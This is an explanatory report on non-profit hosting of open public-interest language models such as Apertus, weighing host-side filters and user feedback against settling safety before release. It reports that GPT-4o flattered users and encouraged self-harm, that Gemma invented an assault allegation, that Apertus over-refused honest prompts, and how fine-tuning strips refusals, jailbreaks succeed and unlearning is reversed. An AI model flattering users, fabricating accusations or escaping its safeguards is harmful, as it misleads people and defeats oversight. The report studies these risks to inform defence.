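# Non-profit hosting of public-interest AI models: safety, user feedback and responsibility for harm

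## What public-interest models are and how they reach users

Public-interest AI models are language models that universities, public laboratories and non-profit organisations build for general benefit and release free for anyone to download, run, change and share. The best documented is Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre first released in September 2025. Running a large model takes expensive hardware and technical skill, so most people can use these models only if someone else hosts them online. Companies do this for money, and since 2025 a non-profit, the Public AI Inference Utility, has done it on donated computers for Apertus and a few other public models.

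### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The program takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Engineers call this inference. Training is the earlier and far more expensive stage that sets the weights. The developer's computers process an enormous body of text and repeatedly make small changes to the weights to improve the model's predictions of the next token. The first Apertus model was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*).

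After its original training, a model does little more than continue text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples, makes it follow instructions and hold a conversation. Developers also use fine-tuning to add safeguards, such as refusing to help with a weapon. Because fine-tuning costs much less than the original training and works on any copy of the model, anyone with a copy can also use it to remove those safeguards. Xu and colleagues concede that this is true of their own model.

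An "open" AI model may be open-weight or fully open. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained weights, the numbers the model uses to compute its output. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most of what people call open-source AI is only open-weight, so outsiders get the model without the training data or a record of how the developer made it. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the data, code and methods. The Apertus team publishes its values too, in a charter of principles that guides the model's training.

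Full openness makes a model easier to inspect. Ai2, an American non-profit that builds fully open models, says its published material has helped independent researchers find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge. But full openness does not give anyone more control over copies of the model, because people who have downloaded the weights can do the same things with them whether or not the training data are public.

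### The main models and their makers

The forerunner is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model released in 2022. BigScience, a grassroots collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, trained it on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay as an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT models.

Apertus was developed by EPFL in Lausanne, ETH Zurich and the supercomputing centre CSCS. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Switzerland Shows Us an Alternative to Corporate AI*, estimate that the computing for the first version would cost $36 million to $100 million at commercial rates. They found its benchmark scores roughly level with those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, accepts images and sound as well as text and scores higher than its predecessor on nearly every benchmark. It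 is still far behind the strongest commercial models, and its makers are not trying to match them. Imanol Schlag, one of the three project leads, says in EPFL's release statement, *Apertus 1.5*, that the aim is a trustworthy base on which other organisations can build.

SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages from AI Singapore, a government-backed programme that began the work in 2023. The Singaporean minister Tan (2025) said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that it is one of two national language models under a S$70 million scheme. AI Singapore trained the earliest versions from scratch, but later mostly fine-tuned other developers' open-weight models. Its *SEA-LION v4* download page lists fourth-generation versions built on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and one built on Apertus.

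The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained Spain's ALIA, which specialises in the country's co-official languages. It came out in January 2025 to what Sanders and Schneier call a rocky reception, and a version that follows instructions better came out that December.

OLMo is Ai2's series of models. The late Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded the institute in 2014, according to the news site GeekWire. In November 2025, Ai2 published the weights of *Olmo 3* along with the whole development process. On 30 November 2026, it added Olmicro, five small models for studying how abilities develop during training.

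All of these models are little used, even compared with other open models. Tan and colleagues found that in late January 2026, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the main download site for open models, while the 7B version of OLMo 3 had about 170,000.

Supporters call the wider project "public AI". Sanders and Schneier count themselves and Henry Farrell among the first to argue for it, in the weeks after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. They objected to corporate incentives, and thought a public developer could train on properly licensed data, offer the model at cost as a utility does, and answer to citizens instead of shareholders. The Mozilla Foundation, Brookings and others have since made similar cases. Tan and colleagues propose a programme of public money for running and adapting models as well as training them, access for everyone, hosting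 by publicly accountable institutions, and commitments on openness and safety from private firms. Joshua Tan is also the lead maintainer of the Public AI Inference Utility, so he is arguing for something his own organisation supplies.

The word "public" is used loosely for these projects. Ai2 is a private non-profit that gets computing from Google and Nvidia. SEA-LION is a state project built largely on corporate model weights. Apertus has public funding and public employees, but its scientists have deliberately kept it independent of Swiss political institutions. Sanders and Schneier note that it therefore lacks the oversight citizens would expect of a water or power company.

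### Why free weights are not enough

Tan and colleagues describe weights on their own as "inert", and the size of large models supports that description. The 70B Apertus takes up about 132 gigabytes. Normally all of it must be held in the fast memory of graphics processors while the model runs, and the launch command in the developers' model card, swiss-ai's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, splits the 70B across four of them. Engineers have compressed the model to 49 gibibytes by storing many of the weights less precisely. It then fits on a single processor with 96 gigabytes of memory, but is still much too large for a household laptop.

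Besides hardware, the weights need serving software, and a wrong setting in that software can change the model's output. Before the release of version 1.5, the firm OnPrem.ai found that the 70B model was inventing information. It would request data from an outside tool, then make up the reply instead of stopping to wait for it. The cause was a faulty configuration, which the developers corrected. OnPrem.ai also found that one way of compressing the 8B model completely broke its arithmetic. An amateur who ran into either problem would probably have blamed the model itself.

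A modest organisation with some technical skill can run a public-interest model itself. Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus locally to prepare items for its daily newsletter, and the Canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider. In the statement accompanying the first release of Apertus, EPFL recommends the 8B model for individual use. Tan and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that only "a small elite" can use weights that nobody hosts, although someone with only a phone usually cannot run them, or can run a small version at best.

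The laboratories that train public-interest models do not serve them to the general public either. *About the Inference Utility* (2025), from the non-profit host Public AI, explains that national supercomputing centres are not set up to serve the public around the clock. CSCS did announce its own service with Apertus 1.5, but only for its users and the Swiss academic community.

### One request, from the user to the weights and back

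Suppose a tenants' association in Geneva offers its members a chatbot for questions about rent. The association is the deployer because it has put a model to use in a service. When a member types a question, the association's website adds standing instructions, such as what the service is for and which subjects to avoid, and sends everything to a host, the body that runs the model. The host may first pass the text through a host-side filter, separate software that blocks forbidden requests. It then runs the weights and may filter the answer as well. The answer goes back to the website, where the member reads it, and the developer is not involved at any stage.

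Of the four parties, the host sees the most and can act the fastest. It processes requests from every deployer it serves and can keep records of them if its privacy rules allow. It can cut off an abusive customer or tighten a filter the same day, and it can replace the weights with a newer version without deployers having to download anything. The association sees only its own members' conversations, but it knows what the answers are for, so it can spot a wrong notice period that the host would miss. It can also rewrite the model's instructions or switch to another model. The member sees a single answer and can complain about it.

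The developer learns of a bad answer only if another party reports it. Checking hosts from outside is also awkward. In September 2026, Xu and colleagues timed the 70B Apertus at five outside providers and on their own machines, and replies of the same length took from 1.9 to 4.3 seconds. They could not compare the quality of the answers because most of their tests need a kind of access that several providers do not offer, and request limits slowed the rest. The developer can still correct a fault in the next version of the weights, but each host decides whether to switch to it.

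### A copy that travels

The official page for Apertus 1.5 offers the model as a gated download, so users must first agree to the licence and to an acceptable-use policy (a written list of forbidden uses) and provide a username and an email address. The developers can then email users about updates, but they cannot see what happens to the file.

The developers strongly advise fetching new weights every six months so that copies of the model reflect requests to delete personal data. When someone makes such a request, the developers try to remove the details from the training data and release new weights at least twice a year. Swiss-ai supplies no output filter to catch the details in the meantime, and copies already downloaded don't change unless their holders replace the weights.

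Some holders also modify the model. AI Singapore took the 8B version of the first Apertus, trained it further on about 6.4 million examples in English and Southeast Asian languages, and published the result in February 2026. AI Singapore's *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* is now on Hugging Face and on Ollama, a site that lets users download and start a model with a single command. Featherless, a commercial host, offers it too. Its page, *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026), includes a warning that the model "has not been aligned for safety", so it is unclear how many of the refusals trained into Apertus survived the further training. The listed licences also differ, with Apache 2.0 on Ollama's page and MIT, another open licence, on Featherless's.

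By this point, control over the model is split among several organisations. Featherless can monitor and refuse requests on its own service. Hugging Face or Ollama can take down a listing, which stops new downloads from that site but doesn't affect existing copies. AI Singapore can publish a corrected version, and the Swiss developers can ask it to do so. People who download the model from Ollama never pass through the Swiss developers' gate, and if they run it on their own machines, no developer or host can see or refuse their requests.

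AI Singapore was very careful in how it released its modified model. It put its name on the model, released the data it used and included a warning. Someone who deliberately removed the safeguards could distribute a copy through the same channel anonymously and without a warning.

A non-profit host therefore has real control over the traffic it serves but none over copies of the model that run elsewhere. Does such hosting, with users and deployers reporting problems, make public-interest models safer? And who is responsible when a copy that nobody can recall causes harm: the people who trained the model, the person who changed it, or whoever was running it at the time?

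## The case for non-profit hosting as a safety channel

Tan and colleagues make the fullest case for having accountable institutions run open models, in a position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the paper is about access, and safety is only one of several reasons they give why publishing weights is not enough, but the safety argument can stand on its own. The Public AI Inference Utility is the obvious place to check that argument, because they cite it as a working example and its engineers have written a good deal about how it operates.

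### The argument for accountable hosts

Tan and colleagues concede that openly released models are often less safe than closed ones. Many are research products that nobody prepared for public use. Preparing them takes red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults), further training to correct its behaviour, and monitoring for new harms after release. This work continues as long as people use the model, and Tan and colleagues doubt that volunteers and underfunded organisations can keep it up.

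The way universities reward researchers makes the problem worse. Imanol Schlag of the Apertus project told Sanders and Schneier that maintaining a model for civic use involves many tasks that don't lead to publications or count towards tenure. Once the model and its paper are out, researchers have an incentive to move on to the next project.

The safety argument also rests on information about how people use a model. A company that runs its own model sees what people ask and which answers they reject. It can use both for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. The makers of an open model see very little of this, because the records stay with the hosts and deployers that served the requests. These organisations often have no agreement to share data, and unclear copyright and differing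 national laws make sharing risky. Tan and colleagues call such data "stranded", and think this limits how much developers can improve open models by learning from their failures.

Suppose Apertus told one user at each of fifty hosts the same wrong dose for a drug. Each host would see only one odd answer, whereas a single host serving all fifty people might notice a pattern.

Tan and colleagues therefore want publicly accountable hosts, such as governments, national laboratories, universities and non-profits. They prefer these to companies partly because a company can withdraw a hosted model at any time.

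Tan and colleagues also expect public hosting to make models easier to audit. Outside auditors who test a commercial model over the internet often can't confirm which version they are testing, and the company can revoke their access. The paper cites a four-level scale from AVERI, an AI auditing institute. Level 1 is limited testing by outsiders, roughly today's practice, and level 4 would be strong enough to support an international treaty. Tan and colleagues think public infrastructure could make levels 3 and 4 the norm, because funders could require that auditors get access and that each version be preserved, and because the organization running the computers would be separate from the one whose model is being audited.

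If safety work lacks steady money, though, a funder could pay the developer to test the model more thoroughly before release, and no host would be necessary. Tan and colleagues write that developers make critical safety decisions while choosing data and training the model, which means much is already settled by the time the weights are released. A host adds something only where safety work depends on seeing the model in use or controlling how people use it.

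### How a request travels through the Utility

The Utility, a grant-funded project of the American non-profit Metagov, opened with the first Apertus release, and Public AI counted more than 15,000 users and 300 developers in the first week. Its engineers built part of the system on Amazon's cloud in Zurich. *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, by Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, describes that part step by step. They work for the system's suppliers, Amazon, Intel and Public AI, so the paper is more useful on how the parts fit together than on how well they perform.

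A member of the public types a question into a chat page built with the open-source program Open WebUI. Amazon's web firewall screens the connection for attacks on the site, and a login service called Cognito checks the user's identity. A developer's software connects separately, using an API key, which works like a password for programs. A gateway then passes both kinds of request to a server running the chosen model. The 70B Apertus runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and the 8B version runs on cheaper Intel server chips.

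The filters work at the gateway. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) explains that a router program called LiteLLM limits each user's requests and applies Bedrock Guardrails, a commercial filtering service from Amazon. The filters look for personal data, abuse and prompt injection, which is text written to make a model ignore its instructions. Jourdan and colleagues add that the filters block prohibited topics and act on each request to either size of Apertus. Neither account makes clear whether the filters also check the model's answers.

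The engineers recall that it took some trial and error to work out whether the router should come before or after the filters, and where to place Amazon's safety features in the path of the traffic. Placement matters because a filter protects only the requests that pass through it. The filters add about 5 to 8% to the response time, or 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on a reply that would otherwise take four seconds, which few people would notice.

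The Utility never ran only in Zurich. Around the launch, a significant share of requests went to the cloud company Exoscale in Austria and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Some prompts go straight to the model maker's own computers, according to *The Life of a Chat*, a draft guide to how the Utility handles conversations. If the same router sits in front of all these machines, the same filters could cover them, but the published descriptions establish this only for Zurich.

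According to Public AI's *Become a Model Partner*, the Utility runs the website, directs traffic, switches to another server when one fails, stores the data and handles legal compliance. The model maker supplies the weights and can add its own computing power, while other partners donate most of the machines. Under Public AI's *Become an Inference Partner*, each of these partners names a contact for technical and press matters and can join weekly office hours.

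None of these lists includes safety testing. Public AI gives priority to models with a clear national or scientific identity, a news hook and government support. It does not mention testing a model before putting it online. At launch it called its models "vetted" but didn't describe the vetting.

### What a host can do that a file cannot

Whoever runs a downloaded model chooses all the software around it. The developer can recommend a filter, but the person running the model can leave it out. A host decides whether to include the filter for everyone who uses its service.

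*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) catalogues twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling a model while it runs. Large commercial providers already have working technology for fifteen of them. The paper also rates each one against twelve kinds of adversary, with three levels of capability for each of four roles (developer, deployer, user and modifier). The evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which are all far larger than Public AI, so a small host may well do worse.

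Ansari considers filters on a model's answers adequate against two of the twelve adversaries, partly effective against five and inadequate against the other five. Their big advantage over built-in safeguards is that fine-tuning the model doesn't remove them. A host could serve AI Singapore's modified Apertus behind the same filters as the original, whether or not its refusals survived the extra training.

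A host can also install a filter that did not exist when the model came out. On the download page for the first version, *Apertus 70B 2509*, Swiss AI asked users to check back regularly for a filter that would remove the personal data of people who had requested deletion. When version 1.5 came out, Swiss AI still had not released one. If it does, a host could install the filter once for all its users, while everyone with a private copy would have to hear about it and install it themselves. The Utility's existing filter for personal data probably doesn't do this, because filters of that type usually look for patterns such as phone numbers, not for the data of specific people who have requested deletion.

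A host also has the less obvious power to control a model's settings. In Public AI's *Getting Started*, the Utility lists the settings it uses for its own chat page, including two recommended by swiss-ai that control how much randomness goes into choosing each token. It also adds standing instructions written for Swiss or Singaporean users. A faulty configuration was enough to make the 70B Apertus invent information in OnPrem.ai's tests, and a host allows one competent team to get the configuration right for thousands of people.

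Rate limits are only a partial safety measure. Around the launch, Public AI limited developers to 20 requests a minute, which still allows 28,800 a day from a single key. This can stop a program from flooding the service, but it doesn't prevent someone from getting one dangerous answer. Public AI presents the limit as a way to share capacity fairly.

Public AI can also suspend accounts. Its *Terms and Privacy* forbids malware, phishing, harassment, political manipulation and many other uses, and allows the host to close any account for any reason. But some users have no account to close. Public AI's announcement of the new Apertus, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), includes a no-login link to the 8B model. Developers can also reach the Utility with a Hugging Face login (Hugging Face, 2025), and Public AI would probably need Hugging Face's help to stop one abuser among them. An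 account may also belong to a deployer with many users. If Public AI cut off the Geneva tenants' association over one abusive member, all the other members would lose their chatbot too.

A host needs logs to use its other powers, because without them it can't tell which prompt, settings and model version produced a bad answer. Public AI keeps technical logs for up to 90 days, and may keep data on abuse for longer. Ansari gives 30 days as OpenAI's default for abuse-monitoring logs and 90 days as Google's standard, so Public AI is in the normal range.

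According to *The Life of a Chat*, staff look at conversations only when they need to run the service or investigate a security or legal problem, and conversations go to the model's developer for training only if the user opts in. This weakens the argument about stranded data, at least for now. If fifty people use the same host, the fifty wrong doses are all in one database, but somebody still has to look for them and tell the developer.

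Letting researchers read conversations reduces users' privacy. The terms on Public AI's website let it give vetted academics raw copies of the database, which may include usernames, email addresses and conversations, unless a user opts out. A copy of the *Terms and Privacy* dated 12 September 2025 instead lets researchers see only the chats of users who opted in. The opt-out version is better for safety research, but it lets Public AI share the data of users who never read the terms.

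Metagov has created a second hosting service that limits what the host can monitor. According to Inference Cooperative's *AI, governed together*, members can choose models that run in encrypted enclaves, isolated areas of a computer that even the host cannot read. The host can't review those conversations after a complaint, and any filter would have to run inside the enclave. Non-profit status is as good a reason to protect users from monitoring as to monitor them, so supporters can't assume that a public-spirited host will monitor conversations.

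A host can replace a model for all its users at once, which is its clearest advantage over distributing the model as a file. Public AI was running Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, the day of its release, while people with their own copies had to download the new weights themselves. That was a planned upgrade, and Public AI has not described an emergency replacement, but the process would be much the same.

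A host can also withdraw a model altogether, sometimes within days. On a Friday in autumn 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's open-weight model, had invented a sexual assault allegation against her and links to fake news articles to support it. By Monday, Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models (Nusca, 2025, *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*). Developers could still use it through Google's programming interface (Android Authority, 2025), and copies on other people's machines were unaffected. Google was both host and developer, and someone less prominent than a senator might have waited longer.

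### Rules and complaints

Such a person would not find it easy to complain to the Utility. But Public AI publishes terms of service and a privacy policy, and offers several ways to get in touch. Developers can report technical problems on the code-sharing site GitHub or fill in a form about their experience with Apertus. Users of the chat page can attach feedback to a conversation. Anyone can write to a general email address, which is the only contact in the footer of its home page apart from the terms.

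The terms contain no procedure for reporting a dangerous or defamatory answer. Public AI promises to respond to requests about personal data within 30 days and to investigate security incidents, but sets no deadline for dealing with a complaint about what a model wrote. It has a process for copyright notices, but the terms do not name the "designated contact" who should receive them. The clause headed "Enforcement and Appeals" covers only enforcement, so a user whose account Public AI closes by mistake has no stated way to appeal. Public AI may share overall figures on safety and abuse with its partners, but it does not commit to telling a developer about a particular fault. This last omission matters most for Tan and colleagues' case, because passing on faults is a large part of the role they want hosts to play.

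Public AI's own documents are not always consistent. Public AI tells prospective model partners that it handles compliance with laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, but in its terms it advises anyone who needs formal GDPR documents not to use the service. Jourdan and colleagues write that the Zurich system keeps user data within Swiss jurisdiction, but according to the terms, the Utility does not currently offer localised data storage outside the United States. The Zurich servers may process the prompts while the main database is in the United States, though neither document explains this.

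Public AI is frank about other limits in its terms, where it describes itself as a small non-profit without formal security audits and asks people not to use the service for sensitive data. It is reasonable for an organisation of that size to start with an email address and improve from there. But the argument for these hosts depends on their being "accountable", and so far the Utility has given outsiders few ways to hold it to account when an answer does harm.

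### What the launch cost

For the launch of Apertus, Public AI planned to use three groups of eight Nvidia A100 processors in Zurich, which would cost about $124,000 in Amazon computing credits over three months. Running all 24 processors around the clock for 91 days would total about 52,000 GPU-hours, at $2.37 each. The engineers aimed to serve about 2,500 simultaneous users, a figure they chose by comparison with the launch of Meta's Llama 3, which they estimated had peaked at about 5,000. The plan works out to roughly 100 users per processor and about $50 per simultaneous user over the three months.

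Public AI used its credits much more slowly than it had projected. The engineers attribute this to careful routing, moving some of the work to Intel chips, and batching, in which a processor works on many requests together. Batching kept the processors about 70 to 80% busy without a queue building up. The engineers have not published the final cost. Jourdan and colleagues report "thousands of concurrent users at peak" for the Utility as a whole, so demand was at least close to what the engineers had planned for.

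These figures support the case for non-profit hosting. The Zurich launch was planned to cost between 0.1 and 0.4% of Sanders and Schneier's estimate for training the first Apertus at commercial rates. A government that has paid for a model could make it available to everyone for a while at very little extra cost.

But the $124,000 covers only computing at a single site. It leaves out the machines that other partners donated, the Amazon staff who spent late nights on the launch, and the Utility's own staff. Most of the safety work that Tan and colleagues have in mind is done by people, who read complaints, test models and work out why an answer went wrong. Public AI reports the filters' effect on speed but has given no figure for staff time spent on safety. Its launch newsletter mentioned more than 40 volunteers, and its home page still asks people to contribute code. Tan and colleagues doubt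 that volunteers can sustain safety work, and that doubt applies to the Utility until it can pay for enough staff.

### Whether hosting has prevented harm

Public AI has documented that it installed filters, set limits, wrote rules and put a new version online on the day of release. Supporters infer that all this makes Apertus safer in practice, but Tan and colleagues offer no measurement of it. Public AI does not appear to have published how many requests it blocked, accounts it suspended or faults it passed on to developers. Its privacy policy lists "safety and abuse prevention metrics" among the things it may share with partners, so some of these numbers may exist.

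Researchers could make a first measurement fairly easily by sending the same few thousand harmful requests to the Utility and to an unfiltered copy of Apertus, then comparing how many dangerous answers each returns. They would also have to send harmless requests on similar subjects, because a filter that blocks every question about medicines would prevent useful answers as well as dangerous ones. The results would show how well the filters work, but not how much harm they prevent, because someone the Utility refuses can try another host or download the weights, and no host can see whether they did.

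Ansari's ratings suggest that a host is likely to be best at protecting people who mean no harm and would struggle to run a model themselves. The twenty controls mostly work when the host is cooperative and the user has low or medium capability, but none is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Well-meaning users are better off with a properly configured model that somebody keeps up to date, so hosting could do them some good even if the Utility never stops a deliberate attack.

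## The case that safety must be settled before release

Critics of the hosting argument worry most about the person whose dangerous request is refused by a host and who then downloads the weights. They hold that the developer has to deal with a model's dangers before publishing it, because nothing a host does will affect someone who runs the model without one.

Two recent publications set out this case in detail. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of unsolved problems by a group from universities, safety organisations, Hugging Face and the UK's AI Security Institute. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. Neither group opposes open weights,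 and both discuss their benefits.

### Why nobody can take a release back

Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot close a model that is already open. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own computers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

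*Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the model had passed four million downloads a year after its launch. The number of copies in use is probably much smaller, since one organisation may download the same file many times, but nobody can recall those copies.

The usual safeguards don't change this, because anyone with a copy can leave out the filters and train the model to stop refusing. Casper and colleagues still think filters are well worth releasing alongside a model. But people have already fine-tuned thousands of open language models to disable their safeguards, and modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

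The remaining safeguard is a limit on the model's ability. If a model knows too little to help with a weapon, an attacker gains nothing by removing its refusals. The developer largely determines what a model can do by choosing its size and training data, and then decides whether to publish it. On this view, safety depends mostly on the decision to publish, because it is the last decision that affects everybody.

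The argument is much weaker for accidents, since users who mean no harm are not trying to get around filters. Casper and colleagues survey only technical methods particular to open weights, so they leave out user feedback, usage policies and the withdrawal of faulty models. They add that these measures may still be crucial.

### Why the threshold is lower for open weights

A risk threshold is the point at which a developer should hold a model back or add protections. Tse and colleagues base their thresholds on four dimensions. The first is the deployment environment, meaning where people run the model and who oversees them. A company that serves its own model can set the same rules for every customer. Once the weights are public, the model may run in a hospital or on an unidentified person's laptop, under any country's laws.

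The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless engineer or a fault in the model itself. Tse and colleagues sort people into four groups by skill and resources: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. An open release reaches all four groups at once. A professional team can also remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, so that ordinary users only need to know how to download it.

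A model's enabling capability is what it could contribute to a given harm if it had no safeguards. Testers can judge a closed model as the company sells it, with its refusals and monitoring on. For an open model, Tse and colleagues want testers to estimate the most capability a well-resourced group could get by training the weights further.

The last dimension, societal resilience, is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it. It is higher, for example, where DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences and software makers fix security holes quickly.

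A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors together outweigh the fourth. Suppose a closed model and an open one get the same score on a test of hacking skill. The closed model's provider can watch for attacks and cancel accounts, which prevents some of the harm. The open model has no such protection, more kinds of people can access it, and further training may make it better at hacking than it was in the test. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower score than a closed one.

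Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower. They ask for a holistic judgement across the four dimensions, which leaves a lot of discretion to a developer that wants to publish, such as Z.AI. Societal resilience is also awkward to apply. They write that the answer can depend on the resilience of the "receiving society", but a model published for download is available to every society at once, including those least able to cope.

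The judgement puts a model in a green, yellow or red zone. A green model can be released in full, and a red one stays unpublished. A yellow model calls for restricted or gradual release, because the usual ways of managing moderate risk, such as checking customers' identities and filtering their requests, stop working once the weights are public. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 gradually in 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more people got access over the internet, and the company published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

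Gradual release would let a non-profit host be useful before publication. One yellow-zone option is to host a model while its developer is still deciding whether to release the weights. If Public AI had put Apertus 1.5 online a month before the weights came out, instead of on the same day, the developers could have learned how the public used the model while they could still withdraw it. That month of hosting would probably have done more to prevent deliberate misuse than any month afterwards, because attackers would have had no other way to get the model.

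### How the Apertus team reviewed version 1.5

The Apertus developers reason in much the same way. Xu and colleagues write that reviewers must judge what the model could do without its refusals, and that a single risk can block a release if it is both likely and serious enough. Tse and colleagues ask only for simplified evaluation and self-governance for models well below the frontier, and the Apertus developers did a good deal more than that.

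It began with training meant to make the model safe for people who are not attacking it. The second stage consisted of standard benchmarks. One of these, HarmBench, is a collection of harmful requests, and the team used a subset containing direct requests and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that people have written to get around refusals. The team also used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Xu and colleagues report these results:

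| Model | Successful attacks on the HarmBench subset | Correct answers on WMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 35.2% | 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 26.5% | 53.5% |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 31.9% | 54.9% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 29.1% | 56.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 21.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.6% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2% | 57.1% |

The new 8B model complies with only 1.3% of plain harmful requests, but 31.5% of the jailbreaks succeed. Qwen3.5 9B, a model of about the same size, does far better. Xu and colleagues say their figures are consistent with the main defence against misuse of Apertus being "capability limitations, rather than alignment". That would mean misuse is limited mainly because the model isn't good enough to give a malicious user much help.

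The refusals are a considerable burden on honest users. Xu and colleagues tested the model on a hard set of prompts that look harmful but are mostly innocent. The 8B version refused 3.6% of them after the first round of instruction training and 81.5% by the end of safety training. For the 70B, refusals rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of the prompts do deserve a refusal, so the team treats the figures only as evidence of a trend, but the trend is steep. Honest users have to put up with this caution even though a determined attacker can remove it, and some may turn to modified copies that have no refusals.

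The third stage was a manual review of every release candidate, which could stop publication. Reviewers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it is less well resourced, uses a different alphabet and has many speakers in Switzerland. For malicious uses, they tested each candidate alongside a version without refusals. The project's safety and security lead then recommended whether to release the candidate.

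Outside evaluators also got early access, including to the versions without refusals. The security firm Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested hacking ability. Spiez Laboratory, the federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, looked at weapons, and the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed the overall risk. Separately, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations checked whether the models were ready for practical use in the month before release. During these checks, OnPrem.ai found the faulty configuration in the 70B.

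For the weapons test, the reviewers imagined a moderately skilled attacker working at home. The versions without refusals produced realistic-looking recipes, but none was enough on its own to build the weapon, and none went beyond what is already on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found the models of limited use for attacks and well behind other common open-weight models. They were also too unreliable at following a fixed output format to be used for automated attacks.

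The reviewers found that, in Serbian, the models refused less often, failed to warn users about harmful health advice, and sometimes went along with a made-up lawsuit against a real person. The last of these faults is similar to the one that led Senator Blackburn to complain about Gemma. The team released the models anyway, partly because the models did better on these points than other widely used open models.

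The Apertus review is serious for a university project, and it is unusual. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing the effects of hostile fine-tuning before release. The Apertus review, as Xu and colleagues describe it, did not go quite that far. Testing a version without refusals shows what the model already knows. Tse and colleagues also want to know what an attacker could teach it, which would require training a copy on dangerous material in a secure setting and testing the result. The Swiss team keeps its manual test criteria private because they could help malicious people, and it provides the full review report only on request, so most readers cannot check the conclusions.

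### What changes as public models improve

The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker each time the model improves. Both sizes of Apertus gained about two points on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, between versions 1.0 and 1.5. Xu and colleagues note that the rise came with general improvement. They did not try to lower the score, because the knowledge it measures overlaps with ordinary competence.

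Some of the limits that reassured the reviewers are also faults that the developers want to fix. Orange Cyberdefense thought automated attacks were impractical because the models were poor at structured output. Legitimate users need the same skill to connect a model to other software, and the 70B model's score on a test of such tool use has already risen from 58.0% to 70.1%. One of the developers' first goals for the next version is to get the models to combine tools with step-by-step reasoning. If they succeed, they will have to repeat the hacking test because they can't rely on the earlier result.

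The weapons test would also have to expand. The reviewers left out biological and nuclear weapons because an attacker at home would lack the equipment or materials, and because they did not consider such tests a main concern for a medium-sized model. That is reasonable for Apertus today, but would be much less so for a public model near the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)*, a joint statement of research goals, puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones.

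A public developer's model could therefore become very useful but too dangerous to publish without restrictions. Refusals would not solve the problem. The developer would need either to withhold the weights and offer the model only through hosts, or to find safeguards that survive further training.

### Safeguards meant to survive further training

Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if removing it takes a lot of work. Most attempts to build one so far change a finished model, often through "unlearning", training intended to make it forget a subject. The results have been poor. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which researchers reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples. Casper and colleagues add that inventors of these defences often report resistance to thousands of examples, but that even the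 best withstand only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better than changing the model after training, because the model never learns the material. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, filtering out text about biological hazards made one model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as changes made after training did. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it threw out many harmless documents.

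A safeguard that is ten times as resistant to further training can still be cheap to undo. In the biological hazards study, restoring the missing knowledge to a model with 6.9 billion parameters took up to 305 million tokens of further training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that this much training costs less than $100 at current prices.

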